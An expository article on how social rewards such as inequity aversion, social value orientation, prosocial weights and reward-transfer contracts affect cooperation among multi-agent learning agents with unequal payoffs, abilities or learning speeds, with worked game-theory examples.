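# Social rewards among unequal learning agents: fairness and cooperation when payoffs, abilities and learning speeds differ

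## Social dilemmas, social rewards and the ways agents can differ

A learning agent is a computer program that improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. When several agents share an environment and each pursues only its own reward, they can all end up worse off than they need be, much as fishing crews can empty a common fishery. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to prevent this by adding to each agent's reward a term, called a social reward, that depends on how the other agents are doing. Social rewards are usually based on models of fairness and generosity from economics and psychology. They can raise cooperation among identical agents, but their effect is much less clear when one agent earns more than another for the same work or learns faster.

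### Social dilemmas

Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R; if both defect, each receives P. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator S. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines the game as a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of two reasons to defect is present. These are greed (T > R), where an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear (P > S), where it defects to avoid being exploited. The condition 2R > T + S ensures that steady cooperation gives each agent more reward than taking turns at exploiting each other.

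In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so both greed and fear are present, and the temptation T − R is 1. Chicken (T = 4, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0) has greed without fear, since an agent facing a defector does better to cooperate. Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0) has fear without greed, since an agent does better to cooperate with a cooperator but worse to cooperate with a defector. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the only one of the three in which an agent gains by defecting whatever the other does. The calculations below use its payoffs.

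### Learners, and dilemmas that unfold over time

A reinforcement learner observes its surroundings, acts, receives a reward r and adjusts. One common kind, the Q-learner, keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a after observation o. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and after each step corrects the estimate:

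Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

The bracket holds the error, which is the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next observation o′, minus what the learner had expected. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. If the learner expected 2 and the evidence points to 3, a rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 2.1. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the estimates, often from an image of the scene. The rule has no separate term for other agents, which are part of the environment, so a social reward can work by changing r.

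Such learners usually act in simulated worlds where no single action counts as cooperating. In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other agent. An agent cooperates by rarely firing, so cooperation is a pattern of behaviour that comes in degrees. Leibo and colleagues therefore sort policies, meaning complete rules for acting, into a cooperative set and a defecting set. They pair policies from the two sets and treat the long-run returns as R, P, S and T. If these returns satisfy the inequalities at some state of the game, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

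The formal definition of a social dilemma gives both players the same payoffs, such as R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to larger groups by comparing the average return of cooperators with that of defectors for each possible number of cooperators. These averages are a fair summary when the agents are alike, but when agents differ, one cooperator's high return can obscure another's low return.

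### Three social rewards

Inequity aversion began as an account of human behaviour in laboratory games. The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed in 1999 that a person i in a group of n, with monetary payoff xᵢ, has the utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n−1) · Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n−1) · Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other people. The weight α penalises being behind and β penalises being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt require 0 ≤ β < 1 and β ≤ α. With β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it to the person behind. A β of 1 would mean throwing a dollar away merely to shrink one's lead, which they find very implausible. They put no ceiling on α: with α = 4, someone who is behind will pay a dollar to destroy 1.25 dollars of the other's money. The same formula can thus produce generosity or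 spite, depending on who is ahead.

If two identical agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma have α = 1 and β = 0.5, mutual cooperation still yields 3 and mutual defection 1, because neither outcome creates a gap between their payoffs. Defecting on a cooperator yields 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the exploited cooperator gets 0 − 1 × 4 = −4. Greed disappears because exploiting a cooperator now yields less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, as it does for any β above 1/4.

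In a sequential game the formula needs an adjustment, because agents earn their rewards at different moments. An agent that has just eaten an apple would look rich for one step and poor the next. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, a decaying running sum for each agent:

eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t−1) + rᵢ(t)

The agent's reward at step t becomes

rᵢ(t) − α/(n−1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(n−1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

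*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, so an apple loses half its weight in about six steps. Suppose one of two identical agents eats an apple and the other eats one six steps later. Their smoothed rewards are then 0.5 and 1, and with β = 0.1 the later eater loses 0.05 for being ahead, although their totals are equal. Smoothing therefore reduces the effect of timing but doesn't remove it. It also changes the scale of the rewards. An agent earning 1 at every step approaches a smoothed reward of about 9.2, so a given α or β has more weight than in the original formula.

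Social value orientation replaces the gap with a ratio. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, write the ratio of the others' average reward m to the agent's own reward as an angle, and penalise distance from a target angle θ*:

θᵢ = arctan(m / rᵢ), Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ* − θᵢ|

A target of 45° means equal rewards. An agent that defects on a cooperator has an angle of 0°, since the other receives nothing, and its victim has an angle of 90°. Both are 45° off target. With w = 0.04 per degree, each loses 1.8, which leaves the defector with 2.2 and the victim with −1.8. (With angles in radians, the same penalty needs a w of about 2.3, so a value of w is hard to interpret without its unit.) The penalty depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so a split of 40 to 0 incurs the same penalty as one of 4 to 0. In sequential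 games, smoothed rewards again replace the raw ones. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses the same name for a weighted sum of the agent's own outcome and the others' average, which has no target.

The prosocial sum involves no comparison at all. The agent adds the other's payoff to its own with a prosocial weight a:

Uᵢ = rᵢ + a · rⱼ

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses an equivalent form in which the agent gives weight k to the other's reward and 1 − k to its own. Dividing both weights by 1 − k gives a = k/(1 − k), so equal weights (k = 0.5) correspond to a = 1. With a = 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 to each agent, while defecting against a cooperator is worth only 4.

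| Payoff | Original game | Inequity aversion (α = 1, β = 0.5) | Social value orientation (45°, w = 0.04 per degree) | Prosocial sum (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| S | 0 | −4 | −1.8 | 2 |

The two fairness terms turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator, but an exploited agent's reward is even lower, so fear remains. In this game, the prosocial sum removes both greed and fear once a exceeds 1/3, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does.

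### The assumption behind them

Demir and colleagues point out that inequity aversion and social value orientation rest on the assumption that a difference in reward reflects a difference in behaviour. This holds for identical agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where if one agent receives 4 and the other 0, the first has defected against the second. The prosocial sum rests on a related but weaker assumption, that a unit of reward means the same whichever agent receives it.

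Fehr and Schmidt wrote that what people regard as fair is ultimately an empirical question. They took the equal split as their reference point because the "subjects enter the laboratory as equals", know nothing about one another and receive their roles at random. Researchers have since applied the formula to settings where none of these conditions has to hold.

### How agents can be unequal

Demir and colleagues call a sequential social dilemma asymmetric if, at some state s, two agents differ in at least one of the payoffs R(s), T(s), S(s) and P(s), while the dilemma inequalities still hold for both. This definition covers quite different situations.

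Agents may differ in the level of their payoffs. Demir and colleagues describe two prisoners, one of whom has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The prisoner without a record serves 0, 1, 2 or 3 years for T, R, P and S respectively, while the other serves 5, 6, 7 or 8. Each saves one year by defecting on a cooperator, so their incentives match, but even the best outcome for the prisoner with a record is worse than the worst outcome for the other.

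A difference of scale multiplies an agent's payoffs rather than adding a constant to them. In one experiment, Demir and colleagues gave some agents a reward of 0.5 for an apple and others 1.5. Every difference between outcomes, including the temptation to defect, is then three times as large for the agents with the higher reward.

Agents can also differ only in temptation. Suppose two fishing boats share a quota, and one skipper has a buyer for illegal surplus. Both skippers have R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, but T is 5 for that skipper and 4 for the other. The skipper with the buyer gains 2 by cheating, and the other gains 1. While both keep to the quota, nobody could tell them apart by their earnings.

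Sometimes agents get the same reward for each item, but their actions have unequal effects. Demir and colleagues built a version of Harvest, an apple-picking game, in which half the agents fire a wider beam than the rest. In their version of Coins, two agents should each collect only coins of their own colour, but by taking the other's coin, one agent can make only its own colour appear for the next 25 steps. In both games, the agents' returns are equal unless somebody defects.

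Public goods games, in which players pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally, add two more sources of inequality. Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, define endowment as a player's ability to contribute and productivity as how effective the contributions are. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, give player i, who contributes a fraction xᵢ of an endowment eᵢ (here an amount of money, not a smoothed reward), the payoff

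uᵢ = (1/n) · Σⱼ rⱼxⱼeⱼ + (1 − xᵢ)eᵢ

where rⱼ is productivity and the sum includes player i. In their two-player experiment endowments were either 50 each or 75 and 25, and productivities either 1.6 each or 1.9 and 1.3. Take equal endowments of 50 with unequal productivities. If both contribute everything, each earns 80. By withholding the whole endowment the productive player would gain 2.5 and the unproductive one 17.5, because a contributed unit returns 0.95 to the first and only 0.65 to the second. Equal rewards can therefore sit on top of a sevenfold difference in temptation.

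Agents can differ in how much they value the same good, which is mathematically similar to a difference in payoff scale. In one test by Mohamed and colleagues, two of five agents valued an apple at 2 and the others at 1. Unlike with payoff scale, an observer sees the same apple eaten in either case and cannot tell how much it was worth to the agent that ate it.

Unlike the differences above, a difference in learning speed does not change the payoffs. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 agents that repeatedly shift their strategies in whichever direction most improves their payoff. In one population every agent had a learning rate of 0.2; in another the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39. Two agents with the same strategy but different rates face identical payoffs, and the one with the higher rate changes its strategy more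 at each step. The definition of asymmetry above does not cover this difference, and neither do the five categories in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025), which concern what an agent observes, how the environment affects it, how it affects the environment, what earns it reward, and the policy it follows. A learning rate is a property of the learner rather than the game, although it will affect the learner's policy.

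### Agents that differ only in how much they care

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents whose target angles varied, so that some were nearly selfish and others nearly altruistic. These populations were diverse, but their members were not unequal in the sense used here, because an apple was worth 1 to every agent and all had the same actions. "Caring" here is shorthand for the target and weight in the formula.

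*On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) offers a way to make the distinction exact. Two agents are of the same structural type if some relabelling of the game puts one in the other's place and every agent's expected return carries over with the relabelling, whatever policies the agents follow. Two agents can therefore behave differently under one set of policies and still be of the same type. Judged by the rewards of the game itself, a selfish and an altruistic agent in McKee and colleagues' populations are of the same type, while the two prisoners would be of different types even if they cared about each other equally.

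## Game theory: how aversion to inequality can reward defection

Between identical agents, inequity aversion can make cooperation the best reply to cooperation. We can check by hand whether this still holds when the agents are unequal, because in a game played once a social reward only changes the payoffs.

### The condition between equals

An agent that defects on a cooperator gets T and finishes T − S ahead. After the penalty for being ahead, defecting is worth T − β(T − S). Mutual cooperation leaves no gap and is still worth R. Cooperation is therefore a best reply to cooperation when R ≥ T − β(T − S), which rearranges to

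β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S)

The threshold for β is the temptation divided by the payoff gap that defecting creates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, it is 1/4. Fehr and Schmidt state the condition for a public goods game in which each contributed dollar pays *a* dollars to every player. With two players, a player who keeps a dollar gains 1 − *a* dollars and gets one dollar further ahead of the other, so the threshold is 1 − *a*.

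Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent would gain by changing its choice alone, only if both agents have a β at or above the threshold. An agent with a lower β defects whatever the other does. The other's best reply is then to defect too, whatever its own β, because cooperating with a defector yields S instead of P and adds a penalty for being behind. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium when either agent is below the threshold, and it remains an equilibrium when both reach it.

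Which of these equilibria the agents end up in depends on what they expect of each other. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, gives the condition for an agent that believes the other will cooperate with probability q. It should cooperate when

qβ − (1 − q)α ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / (T − S)

If q = 1, this is the threshold above. If q is lower, α enters with a minus sign, because a cooperator risks being left behind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with β = 0.5, an agent with α = 0 cooperates if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. With α = 1 it needs to be 83% sure, and with α = 4 about 94%. So even between equals, aversion to being behind works against cooperation. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each agent cooperates with exactly the probability that leaves the other indifferent, but it is unstable: a slight loss of confidence tips both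 into defection. (A corollary in the same appendix has agents cooperating with certainty although β is below the threshold. That cannot be right, since by the condition above such agents do better to defect at every q.)

Hashidate also looks at agents that do not know each other's weights. In one illustration, T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, with α spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β between 0 and 3. The self-consistent rates of cooperation, meaning those that agents will produce if they expect them, are then 0, about 39% and about 86%. But Fehr and Schmidt cap β at 1, as does Hashidate's own definition. If one redoes the calculation with β spread evenly between 0 and 1, only the rate of 0 is left, even though three quarters of the agents are above 1/4, the threshold for cooperating with a partner who is certain to cooperate. Too few of them would cooperate with an uncertain partner to sustain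 a higher rate.

### The two prisoners

In the example from Demir and colleagues, the two prisoners are i, who has no record, and j, whose record adds five years to every sentence. The following table shows their payoffs after applying inequity aversion, with years in prison counted as negative payoffs.

| Choices of i and j | Payoffs of i and j | Gap | Reward of i | Reward of j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
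| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 5 | −1 − 5β | −6 − 5α |
| i cooperates, j defects | −3, −5 | 2 | −3 − 2β | −5 − 2α |
| i defects, j cooperates | 0, −8 | 8 | −8β | −8 − 8α |
| Both defect | −2, −7 | 5 | −2 − 5β | −7 − 5α |

Prisoner i is ahead in every row, so only i's β and j's α affect their rewards. If i cooperates, defecting moves j from −6 − 5α to −5 − 2α, a gain of 1 + 3α. If i defects, defecting moves j from −8 − 8α to −7 − 5α, the same gain. Without any social reward the gain would be 1, so at α = 1 the term meant to discourage defection quadruples the incentive to defect. Prisoner j defects for any α of zero or more.

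Aversion to inequality has the intended effect on i. Cooperating changes i's reward by 3β − 1 whatever j does, so i cooperates once β exceeds 1/3. This is the same threshold as between two prisoners without records, but here i no longer needs to trust j to cooperate. In equilibrium, i then cooperates and j defects. i serves three years and j serves five, so the gap shrinks from five years to two. If β is below 1/3, both defect and the gap stays at five years.

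For an agent that is always behind, the reward is (1 + α) times its own payoff minus α times the other's, so its reward rises when the other's payoff falls. For an agent that is always ahead, the reward is (1 − β) times its own payoff plus β times the other's, which is a form of altruism. Between equals, who is ahead depends on who defects, and the formula penalises the defector. When a fixed difference in payoffs is too large for the agents' actions to reverse, the formula makes the richer agent permanently generous and the poorer one permanently spiteful. In the prison game, j's defection shortens j's sentence by one year and lengthens i's by two. If j is always behind, defecting therefore raises its reward by (1 + α) + 2α = 1 + 3α.

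Demir and colleagues argue that a method that pursues raw equality treats natural differences as unfairness, penalises agents that are fully cooperating, and can lead agents with lower rewards to defect in order to close the gap. The calculation supports them, although inequity aversion still produces a better outcome here than selfishness. Two selfish prisoners would both defect and serve nine years in total. With inequity aversion they serve eight, and with mutual cooperation they would serve seven. All of the improvement over selfishness comes from prisoner i.

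Somebody might even prefer this result to mutual cooperation, because it gives j, who is worse off throughout, the shortest sentence j can get. Demir and colleagues themselves appeal to progressive taxation, under which people who have more contribute more, and in this equilibrium only the better-off prisoner contributes. But defection redistributes wastefully, since it adds two years to i's sentence for each year it takes off j's. The disagreement is about whether j should be compensated for the five extra years at all. Demir and colleagues treat them as a fact about j's situation that should not count when judging who has cooperated, and their range normalisation would remove the gap at mutual cooperation.

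### The same problem with a target angle

Social value orientation compares rewards as a ratio. The prison payoffs are all negative, and in a ratio of two negative numbers the larger loss looks like the larger gain. At mutual cooperation j serves six years and i serves one, yet j's angle is arctan(1/6), or about 9°, which would normally mean that j was far ahead. Demir and colleagues note that the angle is also ambiguous when one reward is positive and the other negative, because it is negative whether the agent gained or lost.

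Suppose two agents cooperate fully and eat apples at the same rate, but the poorer one earns 0.5 and the richer one earns 1.5. The poorer agent's angle is arctan(1.5/0.5), about 72°, and the richer agent's is arctan(0.5/1.5), about 18°. Both are about 27° from the 45° target, so they receive the same penalty even though both cooperated. With w = 0.04 per degree, the penalty is 1.06, more than twice what the poorer agent earns.

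Either agent can reduce its penalty. If the game allows transfers, the richer agent could give 0.25 to the poorer one and reduce its penalty by 0.5. The poorer agent can instead harm the richer one. If it lowers the richer agent's reward from 1.5 to 1 without gaining anything itself, its angle drops to 63° and its penalty falls by about 0.33. Low-reward agents did something similar when Demir and colleagues trained them in Harvest.

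The incentive to do damage has a limit. The penalty is lowest when the richer agent is reduced to 0.5. If the richer agent loses everything, the poorer one is 45° off target instead of 27°. By this calculation, harm lowers the penalty only if the richer agent keeps more than about 0.17. A single defection that takes everything from a cooperator would therefore increase the penalty, while small, repeated harms would reduce it, so the problem is more serious in sequential games, where agents can usually inflict harm in small amounts.

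With two agents and a target of 45°, the two angles always add up to 90°, so the agent that is behind and the agent that is ahead receive equal penalties. Inequity aversion, by contrast, has a separate weight for each case. The designer could instead give the agents different targets, 72° for the poorer and 18° for the richer, so that neither would be penalized for cooperating. But this requires knowing in advance what each agent would earn if both cooperated.

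### When the effect is weak or absent

Five years is a large gap in a game where no prisoner's own choices and luck can move the sentence by more than three. Suppose the conviction adds d years instead. If d is less than 3, defecting on a cooperator puts j ahead of i by 3 − d, and β begins to act as a brake. The gain to j from defecting on a cooperator is then

1 + αd − β(3 − d)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, this is zero or less only if d is at most 1/3 (four months), so mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium up to that point. Between four months and a year, inequity aversion reduces j's temptation but does not remove it. Beyond a year, inequity aversion makes the temptation larger than it would be between selfish agents.

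Prisoner i's behaviour also depends on the gap. If d is between 4 months and 2 years 8 months, i's best reply to j's defection is to defect, because cooperating would add a year to i's sentence and leave i worse off than j. Both then defect, as selfish prisoners would. If d is larger, i cooperates while j defects. With these weights, moderate inequality therefore produces less cooperation than a very small or very large gap.

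The choice of weights matters too. Hughes and colleagues carried over Fehr and Schmidt's observation that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, so that α exceeds β. This may be true of people, but it is a poor default for unequal agents, because whenever α is positive and at least as large as β, any fixed gap of more than half of T − S increases the poorer agent's temptation to defect. Here T − S is 3, so with any such weights the social reward has stopped helping by the time the gap reaches eighteen months.

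A designer of artificial agents can set α, the weight on being behind, to zero. In the prison game with β = 0.5, this triples the largest gap at which mutual cooperation can last, from four months to a year. It also ensures that the social reward never adds to j's temptation to defect. But once the gap reaches three years, j is never ahead, so β has no effect. The gain from defecting stays at 1, as it is for a selfish agent, and j still defects.

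The perverse effect does not arise when unequal agents earn the same as long as everybody cooperates, as the two skippers who share a fishing quota do. Inequity aversion pushes both toward cooperation, but the threshold for β is 2/5 for the skipper with the illegal buyer and 1/4 for the other. If both have β = 0.3, the skipper with the buyer cheats, and the other's best reply is to cheat as well.

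### Moves in sequence, repetition and punishment

A one-shot game with simultaneous moves leaves out most of the ways agents can respond to each other. Between equals, these responses often help cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt show that if the players of a Prisoner's Dilemma move in turn, even a selfish first mover will cooperate when the second has a β above the threshold, because the second will copy the first's choice. Moving in turn doesn't help in the prison game, because each prisoner's best choice is the same whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to reciprocate when moving second. Real players were less rigid in the laboratory games of *Asymmetric Payoffs in Simultaneous and Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, where unequal payoffs lowered cooperation when players moved simultaneously, but the effect in sequential games depended on the order of play.

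Among equals, concern for fairness can also substitute for patience in an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as Duffy and Munoz-Garcia (2012) find in *Patience or Fairness?*. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, selfish agents will keep cooperating if their discount factor is at least 0.33. With β = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.23 is enough, because exploiting a cooperator is less attractive.

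In the prisoners' case, the same calculation gives the opposite result for j, who needs a discount factor of at least (1 + 3α)/(2 + 3α). This is 0.5 for α = 0 and 0.8 for α = 1, so a j who minds being behind has to be more patient than a selfish one. If i has a β above 1/3, i would rather keep cooperating with a defector than defect in return, so i's threat of permanent defection is not credible. More elaborate arrangements that reward i for punishing might still work if both are patient enough.

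Reciprocity can itself favour equal total payoffs. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) studies strategies that let one player fix a relation between the two players' expected payoffs, whatever the opponent does. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, enforces equal payoffs in the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper also analyses an unequal donation game, in which players can incur a cost to give each other a benefit. In this game, a single player can sometimes enforce equal payoffs, but can never enforce payoffs proportional to the costs of the players' actions.

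Aversion to being behind is supposed to be useful because it motivates punishment. Fehr and Schmidt consider a public goods game with a second stage, in which players can pay to reduce each other's payoffs. Cooperators with a high α are willing to punish free-riders, and the threat can keep selfish players contributing. They cite an experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which roughly 80% of subjects contributed everything in the final round when punishment was possible, while most contributed almost nothing when it was not.

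When agents are unequal, the same disposition leads the poorer one to punish the richer. Suppose that after the prison game j can add a year to i's sentence by adding four months to j's own. With α = 1, j prefers to add another year as long as i's sentence is still the shorter one, whether or not i cooperated. As before, i cooperates and j defects, so i gets three years and j gets five. Then j adds three years to i's sentence and one to j's own. Each serves six years, for a total of twelve, whereas mutual cooperation without punishment would have given a total of seven.

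In sequential games, rewards are also smoothed over time. If the same agents, earning 0.5 and 1.5 per apple, are inequity-averse and use the smoothing values from Demir and colleagues, a reward of 1 adds about 9.2 in total to its recipient's smoothed reward over the following steps. While the poorer agent is behind, and ignoring discounting, eating an apple is worth 0.5 + 4.6α to it, and preventing the richer agent from eating one is worth 13.8α. Blocking therefore becomes more rewarding than eating once α exceeds about 0.055, a weight that would have been almost negligible in the one-shot game.

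## Game theory: how much each unequal agent must care about the others

With the prosocial sum, unlike with inequity aversion, an agent never gains merely because another loses. Inequality still matters because it changes how large each agent's prosocial weight aᵢ must be.

### The weight each agent needs

If agents i and j both cooperate, i's reward is Rᵢ + aᵢRⱼ. If i defects while j cooperates, i's reward is Tᵢ + aᵢSⱼ. Cooperating is therefore i's best reply to a cooperator when

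aᵢ ≥ (Tᵢ − Rᵢ)/(Rⱼ − Sⱼ)

The numerator is i's temptation to defect, and the denominator is the harm i's defection does to j. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when both agents meet this condition. Against a defector, i should cooperate when aᵢ ≥ (Pᵢ − Sᵢ)/(Tⱼ − Pⱼ). This ratio is what i gives up by cooperating divided by what j gains. An agent that meets both conditions cooperates whatever the other does.

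Hashidate gives both thresholds for agents with equal payoffs. They can differ. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, for example, an agent needs a weight of 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator but only 1/4 to cooperate with a defector. Weights between the two turn the game into Chicken. If the threshold against a defector is the higher one, weights in between produce a Stag Hunt instead. (One part of Hashidate's proposition implies that two selfish agents cooperate when fear exceeds greed, which these inequalities rule out.)

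A fixed difference in payoffs does not change the thresholds, because both fractions contain only differences between outcomes. The two prisoners from the last section each need a weight of 1/2, however many years the prior conviction adds. With any higher weight, both cooperate and serve seven years in total, which inequity aversion could not achieve.

An agent with a stronger temptation to cheat must care more about the others. The skipper with an illegal buyer needs a weight of 2/3 to keep to the quota, and the other skipper needs 1/3. If both have a weight of 1/2, the first cheats and the second keeps to the quota.

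In the public goods game from Hauser and colleagues with equal endowments, the unproductive player's temptation is seven times the productive player's. Withholding everything lowers the other player's payoff by 32.5 if the unproductive player does it and by 47.5 if the productive player does. The unproductive player must therefore give the other's payoff a weight of about 0.54, and the productive player about 0.05. The weights differ by a factor of ten because the unproductive player gains more from withholding and also does less harm.

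### When one agent's payoffs are larger

A difference of scale has an even stronger effect. The game T, R, P, S = 4, 3, 2, 1 is the prison game without any record, with four added to each payoff to make them all positive. Between equals, both thresholds are 1/2. An unequal version halves agent A's payoffs to 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and multiplies agent B's by 1.5 to get 6, 4.5, 3 and 1.5.

By defecting on a cooperator, A gains 0.5 and reduces B's payoff by 3, so A needs a weight of 1/6. B gains 1.5 and reduces A's payoff by only 1, so B needs a weight of 3/2. B, whose payoffs are larger, needs nine times A's weight because it gains three times as much by defecting and does a third as much harm. In general, if one agent's payoffs are k times the other's, it needs k² times the weight.

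If both agents give the same weight to each other's payoff, both defect when that weight is below 1/6, and A receives 1 and B receives 3. Both cooperate when it is above 3/2. Between those values, A cooperates and B defects, whatever the other does, so A receives its worst payoff, 0.5, and B receives its best, 6. Raising the shared weight from 0 to 0.6, which would be enough to produce cooperation between equals, therefore halves the poorer agent's payoff and doubles the richer agent's. Inequity aversion had the opposite effect, with the richer agent cooperating and the poorer one defecting.

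B's threshold is above 1 because its defection raises the total payoff from 6 to 6.5. An agent with a weight of exactly 1 maximises the total, so it would defect in B's position. A designer who wants mutual cooperation in this game therefore can't be aiming for the largest unweighted sum of payoffs, and must value a unit of payoff more when it goes to A.

### Measuring how much regard a game demands

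Several researchers have turned thresholds of this kind into a single number for a whole game. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add to each player's payoff a multiple α of the total payoff of all players. (This α is unrelated to the weight in inequity aversion.) The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some equilibrium without randomised strategies maximises this total.

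Apt and Schäfer calculate the selfishness level by dividing a player's gain from deviating from the best outcome by the resulting loss in total payoff, a ratio they call the appeal factor. In the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, a defector gains 1 and the total falls from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 1. The total includes the player's own payoff, so with α = 1 the player counts its own payoff twice and the other's once, which agrees with the prosocial weight of 1/2.

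Other papers combine the same two terms in different proportions, and Apt and Schäfer show how to convert between them. For this game, the four formulas they compare give levels of 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3, so levels from different papers need to be converted to the same formula before they are compared. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) uses an altruism level α, which puts a weight of 1 − α on the player's own payoff and α on the total. With two agents, α equals the prosocial weight a, so here it is 1/2.

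The selfishness level measures how hard cooperation is, and it depends on a game's design. In a public goods game with n players and a multiplier c, it is (1 − c/n)/(c − 1). With a multiplier of 2, it rises from 0.5 for four players to 0.8 for ten. It is infinite in one version of the tragedy of the commons, because at the best outcome for the group, a player who takes very slightly more gains something while the total barely changes. Adding a finite share of the total to each player's payoff, however large, would not remove the incentive to take more.

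Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level stays the same when the same constant is added to all players' payoffs or when all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. Multiplying only one player's payoffs can change the level, and the change can be misleading. In the game between A and B, the total payoff is largest, at 6.5, when A cooperates and B defects. B has no reason to deviate. A would gain 0.5 by defecting, which would cut the total by 2.5, so the selfishness level is 0.2. By this measure the unequal game is much easier than the equal one, but only because the target is now the outcome in which B exploits A.

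### Sharing rewards instead of caring about them

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, start from contracts rather than from altruism. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

rᵢ′ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ rⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents. The symmetrical self-interest level s* is the largest fraction that agents can keep if cooperation is to be their best choice whatever the others do. This is a stricter test than Apt and Schäfer's, which asks only for one good equilibrium. For two agents, the contract creates the same incentives as a prosocial weight of (1 − s)/s. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, s* is 3/4, which corresponds to the weight of 1/3 found earlier.

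Prosocial rewards and contracts create the same incentives but distribute earnings differently. If an agent with a prosocial reward gives up its own earnings for the group, it ends up with nothing from the game, whereas under a contract the other agents pay it.

Equal sharing can make agents give away more than necessary when their actions affect only some of the others. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player Prisoner's Dilemmas in which a player gains 1 by defecting and creates 3 for others by cooperating. In the first, the other two players get 1.5 each, while in the second, the next player in a circle gets all 3. With equal sharing, s* is 3/5 in both games. But in the circular game, if each player shares only with the one whose cooperation benefits it, all three can keep 3/4 of their rewards.

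To find such arrangements, Willis and colleagues use a reward transfer matrix, in which the entry tᵢⱼ is the fraction of agent i's reward that goes to agent j, and tᵢᵢ is what i keeps. The general self-interest level is the largest amount that the agent keeping the least can retain. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, computes it:

maximise z, subject to

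- tᵢᵢ ≥ z for every agent i
- 0 ≤ tᵢⱼ ≤ 1, with each row of the matrix adding up to 1
- Σₖ tₖᵢ · [rₖ(i defects) − rₖ(i cooperates)] ≤ 0 for every agent i and every combination of the others' actions

The last condition is that i does not gain overall by defecting, where the gain is the sum of the changes in everybody's rewards, each weighted by the share that i receives. There are n·2ⁿ⁻¹ conditions of this kind, so the method suits small groups. Each additional player roughly tripled the computing time, and a game with 17 players took 86 seconds on a laptop.

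The players in the circular game are equal, since each affects one neighbour in the same way. The matrix can also help when payoffs follow no pattern. In a three-player game that Willis and colleagues made up for this purpose, agents can keep 36% under equal sharing and 49% under tailored sharing.

But tailored sharing doesn't always help unequal agents. In another of their games, one player, the tycoon, plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the others, who play only with the tycoon. With six players, the tycoon has to give each of the other five 1/8 of its reward and keeps 3/8. Each small player needs to give the tycoon only 1/8, but it would be tempted to defect if it kept more than 3/8, so the remaining half of its reward has to go to somebody else. The general level is 3/8, the same as with equal sharing.

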